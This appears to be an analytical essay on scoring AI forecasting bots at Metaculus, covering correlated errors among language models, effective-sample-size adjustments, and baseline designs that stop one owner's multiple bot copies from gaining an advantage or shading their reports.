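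Without outside forecasts, the group's total relative reward is useless for training. If the baseline is the average of the other answers' scores, the relative rewards always add up to zero, so the model has nothing to learn from. If the baseline is the score of the mean of the other answers, the Brier total depends only on how much the answers disagree, so the model would learn to give the same answer every time, whether or not it was accurate. Using the sum of the raw scores as the joint reward avoids both problems.

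### How closely models' errors match

The best direct evidence on forecasting errors is Spiro's *The Oracle's Fingerprint* (2026). He asked GPT-4o, Claude Sonnet and Gemini 1.5 Pro, made by three different companies, for probabilities on 568 Metaculus questions that had resolved between 2019 and 2025, and calculated each forecast's error as the probability minus the outcome. The errors of GPT-4o and Claude correlated at 0.82, and those of the other two pairs at 0.75 and 0.74, for an average of 0.77. The average barely changed when he removed the questions whose answers the models had probably seen in training. He cites a typical range of 0.1 to 0.3 among people, but that comes from an earlier study, not from these questions.

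The figure of 0.77 overstates how much the models' mistakes have in common, because every model's error includes the same outcome. Suppose two forecasters predict tosses of a fair coin and each picks 40% or 60% for heads at random. Their mistakes about the probability are independent, but their errors have a correlation of 0.96, since both forecasts are too low whenever the coin lands heads and too high whenever it lands tails.

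Luck can't explain all of Spiro's result, though. Metaculus's human crowd had a mean squared error of 0.084 on the same questions, so the unavoidable error for anyone with the crowd's information was at most roughly that large. The variance of the models' errors was about 0.16, so luck alone would produce a correlation of about 0.5 at most. The rest must come largely from mistakes that the models shared and the crowd avoided. The models probably made some of these mistakes because they didn't know the relevant news, since Spiro's prompt contained only the question's title and background.

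A standard formula converts such correlations into an effective number of independent forecasters. If n forecasts have errors with an average correlation of r, they are worth

n/[1 + (n − 1)r]

independent ones. *Shared Item-Level Error Limits the Aggregation of Small Language Models* (2026) credits this adjustment to Kish (1965). With r at 0.77, three models are worth 1.2 independent forecasters, and no number of models is worth more than 1.3. These figures are too pessimistic about the models' judgement, because they treat shared luck as if it were a shared mistake.

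Multiple-choice tests avoid the problem of the shared outcome, since a researcher can check whether two models choose the same wrong answer. Kim, Garg and colleagues (2025) did this in *Correlated Errors in Large Language Models* for 71 models on one public leaderboard and 349 on another. When two models were both wrong, they agreed 60% of the time on the first leaderboard, where guessing would give 33%, and 42% on the second, where guessing would give 13%. On the second leaderboard, sharing a developer raised agreement by about 7 percentage points and sharing an architecture raised it by about 8. More accurate models also agreed more in their errors, even when they came from different companies. The result suggests that switching to a different company's model only partly removes the correlation, although the models were answering exam questions rather than making forecasts.

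In *Diversity is the Strength of the AI Crowd*, Aitchison, Jeen and colleagues (2026) measured how much each model adds to a team. They gave five models the same research on 113 yes/no questions from Metaculus's spring 2025 AI tournament and took three forecasts from each. They then scored every team of five forecasts with at most three from one model. The best team had two forecasts from a fine-tuned version of OpenAI's open model gpt-oss-120b and one each from Gemini 3 Pro, GPT-5 and Grok 4. The next table shows how much the score fell when they removed a model and chose the best team from the rest.

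| Model removed | Loss in Metaculus Baseline points |
|---|---|
| Grok 4 | about 1.7 |
| Fine-tuned gpt-oss-120b | about 0.6 |
| GPT-5 | less than 0.1 |
| Gemini 3 Pro | less than 0.1 |

Grok 4 was the third most accurate model on its own, but its forecasts were less like the others'. GPT-5 and Gemini 3 Pro were nearly interchangeable. The team could have included a third forecast from the fine-tuned model but did better without one, so the limit of three probably didn't determine the result. With 113 questions and no confidence intervals, the order of the models is more reliable than the sizes of the losses, as Aitchison and colleagues say.

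They measured differences between the models' forecasts, which aren't the same as differences between their errors. Douven (2026), in *Wisdom of LLM Crowds*, defines diversity as weakly correlated errors and distinguishes it from a spread of estimates. Random noise would also spread forecasts out, but it doesn't usually make a model hard to replace. The table is therefore better evidence of useful differences than the distances between forecasts are.

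*LLM-based Agents for Forecasting and Prediction* describes similar evidence from a study in which groups of models discussed a question. Discussion improved accuracy when the models were different, but not when every participant was the same model. Less correlated errors in the mixed groups are a plausible explanation, but the study didn't measure the correlation.

### Several bots at Metaculus

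Metaculus limits how many bots one maker can enter for prizes. Its 2024 tournament allowed only one bot per person or team, and its *AI Forecasting Benchmark Series* for spring 2026 allows one prize-eligible bot per user. In general, Metaculus disqualifies anyone who enters a competition more than once, unless that competition's own rules differ. These rules determine who can win money, not whose forecasts count in the baseline.

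Metaculus also enters its own bots, which can't win prizes. It entered 65 in spring 2026, up from 42 in the second quarter of 2025, alongside 111 outside bots. Since Metaculus describes the tournament as one between all the bots, its own presumably count in everyone's Peer scores. If so, they would make up more than a third of an outside bot's baseline. Most of them run different models, but they share a prompt of about 30 lines and usually use the same news service.

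Eleven of them used the same model, DeepSeek-R1, with different search tools. In the full tournament, the other ten would make up about 6% of each bot's baseline. On a separate leaderboard of only Metaculus's own bots, their share rises to 16%, so the group's average lead or deficit shrinks by about a sixth. The overlap creates no incentive to misreport in either case, because these bots have fixed prompts and nobody adjusts them to win.

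Copies that belong to different makers are harder to count. One commenter on the fourth-quarter 2024 results believed that many makers had built their bots on Metaculus's template. By fall 2025, 34 of the 39 makers who answered a survey used a frontier model, according to *AI forecasting in 2026*. In the spring 2026 survey, nine of the ten most successful outside respondents used GPT-5.4 for at least part of their final forecast. They may have combined it with other models and given it different research, so using the same model doesn't make these bots copies. Because the makers compete with one another and choose their policies separately, correlation between their bots doesn't recreate the incentive to shade, though it may distort the measurement of skill.

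Some bot makers look for models that differ from the rest. The highest-placed open-source bot in spring 2026, which came 11th, included Grok because its forecasts had a low correlation with the others in its ensemble. Metaculus also found that teams of two to ten top bots did about equally well, and larger teams did worse. Redundant forecasts would make a team's scores level off but not fall, so the decline more likely came from adding weaker bots, which is also Metaculus's explanation.

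### Excluding an owner or a family

A platform can extend the leave-one-out rule by excluding bots with the same owner, or from the same model family, from one another's baselines. In the six-copy example, this reduces the copy share to zero, so the best common report is 80% with either kind of baseline, even if one developer collects all the rewards.

Excluding copies from each other's baselines, with no other change, makes it more profitable to enter many copies. When an average-of-scores baseline includes the other copies, each of the six earns 44% of what one entry could earn in a field without copies, so together they earn about 2.7 times that amount. With the other copies excluded, each keeps its full lead, and together they earn six times that amount. The platform should therefore pay each family once, based on its members' average score.

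The copies also still make up most of every other bot's baseline. With six copies in a field of ten, they supply two thirds of it. This can be unfair to a good bot that is unrelated to the others. Suppose six copies and one unrelated bot all have an expected Brier score of −0.16, while three weaker bots have −0.20. The table shows their expected relative scores under three versions of an average-of-scores baseline.

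| Baseline | Each copy | The equally good unrelated bot | Each weaker bot |
|---|---|---|---|
| Leave out one bot | +0.013 | +0.013 | −0.031 |
| Leave out the bot's whole family | +0.030 | +0.013 | −0.031 |
| Leave out the family and count each family once | +0.030 | +0.030 | −0.020 |

In the second row, the copies score more than twice as much as an equally accurate bot because their baseline contains fewer strong opponents. Counting each family once removes this advantage and makes the five families' scores add up to zero again.

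Counting the six copies as one entrant, with a sixth of the normal weight each, would reduce the incentive to shade but not remove it if the copies stayed in one another's baselines. When the baseline is the score of the weighted mean forecast, the best common report would be 75.6%, compared with 69.3% at full weight and 80% with exclusion. A weight limit corrects the baseline for other entrants, but it doesn't replace excluding the copies from one another's baselines.

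A family whose members differ may deserve more weight than a single bot. Metaculus faced the same issue with related questions in 2024, and proposed counting a hundred identical questions as one and giving each of N logically related questions a weight of log₂(N + 1)/(N + 1). Six related questions then have a total weight of 2.4. If a platform applied this formula to six related bots, they would supply 44% of an outside bot's baseline instead of 67%. Under Kish's formula, a total weight of 2.4 is right if the six bots' errors have an average correlation of 0.3, but the total should be 1.2 if the correlation is 0.77. Metaculus acknowledges that its question weights are partly subjective, and weights for model families would be too.

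### Missed copies

A platform can exclude only the copies it finds. The next table returns to the case of six copies in a field of ten and shows what happens if the platform removes some of the five other copies from each copy's baseline.

| Other copies found | Remaining copy share | Lead kept, average of scores | Best common report, score of the mean |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0 of 5 | 56% | 44% | 69.3% |
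| 1 of 5 | 50% | 50% | 70.0% |
| 2 of 5 | 43% | 57% | 71.0% |
| 3 of 5 | 33% | 67% | 72.5% |
| 4 of 5 | 20% | 80% | 75.0% |
| 5 of 5 | 0% | 100% | 80.0% |

If the platform finds three of the five copies, the best report is still 72.5%. Each copy it removes makes the baseline smaller and gives the remaining copies more weight, so finding the last copy helps almost as much as finding the first four.

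This favours an average-of-scores baseline when a platform can't be sure of finding every copy. With that baseline, a missed copy shrinks the scores but doesn't reward a dishonest common report. Disclosure rules can also help platforms find copies. Metaculus requires bot makers to share their code or describe how their bots work, and to let its staff inspect the code. That should reveal most bots with the same owner and many with the same base model, if the makers' descriptions are complete.

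### Outside panels

A platform doesn't need to look for copies if it compares every bot with a panel of people or systems outside the pool. The number of copies then has no effect on a bot's score. Even if one policy sets all the copies' reports, it can't influence the baseline as long as the panel can't see those reports.

In 2024, Metaculus used its head-to-head score to compare each bot with the median forecast of ten professional forecasters. It hid each group's forecasts from the other. The resulting ranking could differ sharply from the ordinary one. Metaculus's bot mf-bot-3 ranked 40th among the bots but first against the professionals. One reason was that it lost 383 points on a question about a music award, where it gave 1% to something that happened. The professionals hadn't answered that question, so it didn't count in the comparison with them. Metaculus attributes the differences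 between the rankings mainly to noise, and the bot's average score against the professionals had a 95% confidence interval from −14 to 28.

The main drawback is cost, because a platform has to pay good forecasters. They also answer fewer questions than bots do. In spring 2026, Metaculus's professionals forecast on 99 of the 297 scored questions. They beat a team of ten leading bots by an average of 1.25 points, with a confidence interval of −2.37 to 4.87. A panel that small can reveal large differences, but it can't reliably rank bots with similar scores.

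Metaculus also uses a simpler fixed reference on its model leaderboard. It calculates a skill score from comparisons between pairs of bots and sets GPT-4o's score to zero. Adding ten copies of another model doesn't move that zero point, although it may slightly change the estimates for other models.

An outside panel stops being independent if its members consult the models it is judging. Spiro looked for this influence in 179 Metaculus questions that were open both before and after the launch of ChatGPT in November 2022. The human crowd moved towards the models' forecasts, but Spiro found no significant effect once he accounted for the crowd's movement towards the truth. His test is weak evidence about panels today, because it had only a 23% chance of detecting an effect of the size he estimated and it compared forecasts from before November 2022 with the first ones after January 2023. A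 platform can ask its panel not to use the models, or at least not to look at the bots' forecasts.

### Where a family ends

A fine-tuned model starts as a copy and becomes less like the original as its developer trains it. There may be no clear point at which it stops being a copy. Where to draw the line also depends on which problem the platform wants to fix.

To protect honesty, the platform should group bots that answer to the same person or share a reward, and exclude the bots in each group from one another's baselines. Two different models with one owner belong together, even if their errors are unrelated, because the owner could use one to lower the other's baseline. Five bots built on the same model by competing makers don't need to be grouped. To measure skill, the platform should instead reduce the weight of bots whose errors are similar, whoever owns them.

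A developer's name is a poor guide to which models are similar. In Aitchison and colleagues' data, the fine-tuned OpenAI model differed from a cluster that contained OpenAI's GPT-5 and Google's Gemini 3 Pro. Kim and colleagues found that Google's text-unicorn and Writer's palmyra-x-v3 chose the same wrong answer on 99.87% of the questions both got wrong. They knew of no publicly stated link between the two models, and a rule based on developers' names would have treated them as unrelated.

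Researchers can group models by their errors instead. Bradley (2024), in *LLMs and the Madness of Crowds*, built a taxonomy of language models based on how similar their wrong answers were. *Not All Accuracy Is Equal* (2025) similarly grouped models that forecast epidemics. Even when it divided 58 of them into 20 clusters, the largest cluster contained 14 models with an average error correlation of 0.86.

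This method could go wrong in a tournament, because accurate models tend to make similar errors. If a platform treated the best bots as one family and excluded them from one another's baselines, it would compare each of them only with weaker opponents. Giving these bots smaller weights is safer than excluding them, since it keeps them in the baseline without letting them dominate it. *LLM-based Agents for Forecasting and Prediction* recommends that researchers testing several agents report how much the agents' evidence overlaps as well as which models they use. Two bots that use the same model but read different news may deserve more weight than two bots that use different models but read the same three articles.

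Partial copies weaken the incentive to report honestly less than exact copies do. Suppose a developer adjusts a base model to maximize its own score relative to the mean forecast, and the other five members of its family are fine-tuned variants. All six start at 80%, but whenever the base model's report moves, the variants' reports move half as far. The base model's best report is about 76%, compared with 69% for exact copies and 80% for independent models. A platform would need to know how strongly the variants respond to shared changes, which the correlation of their past errors doesn't show. Two bots can make the same mistakes because they read the same news, even if neither developer's actions affect the other's bot.

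However a platform defines a family of bots, it should assign bots to families before a question opens, using data from earlier questions. If it grouped bots by their current forecasts, a bot could change its forecast so that a strong rival joined its family and was excluded from its baseline.
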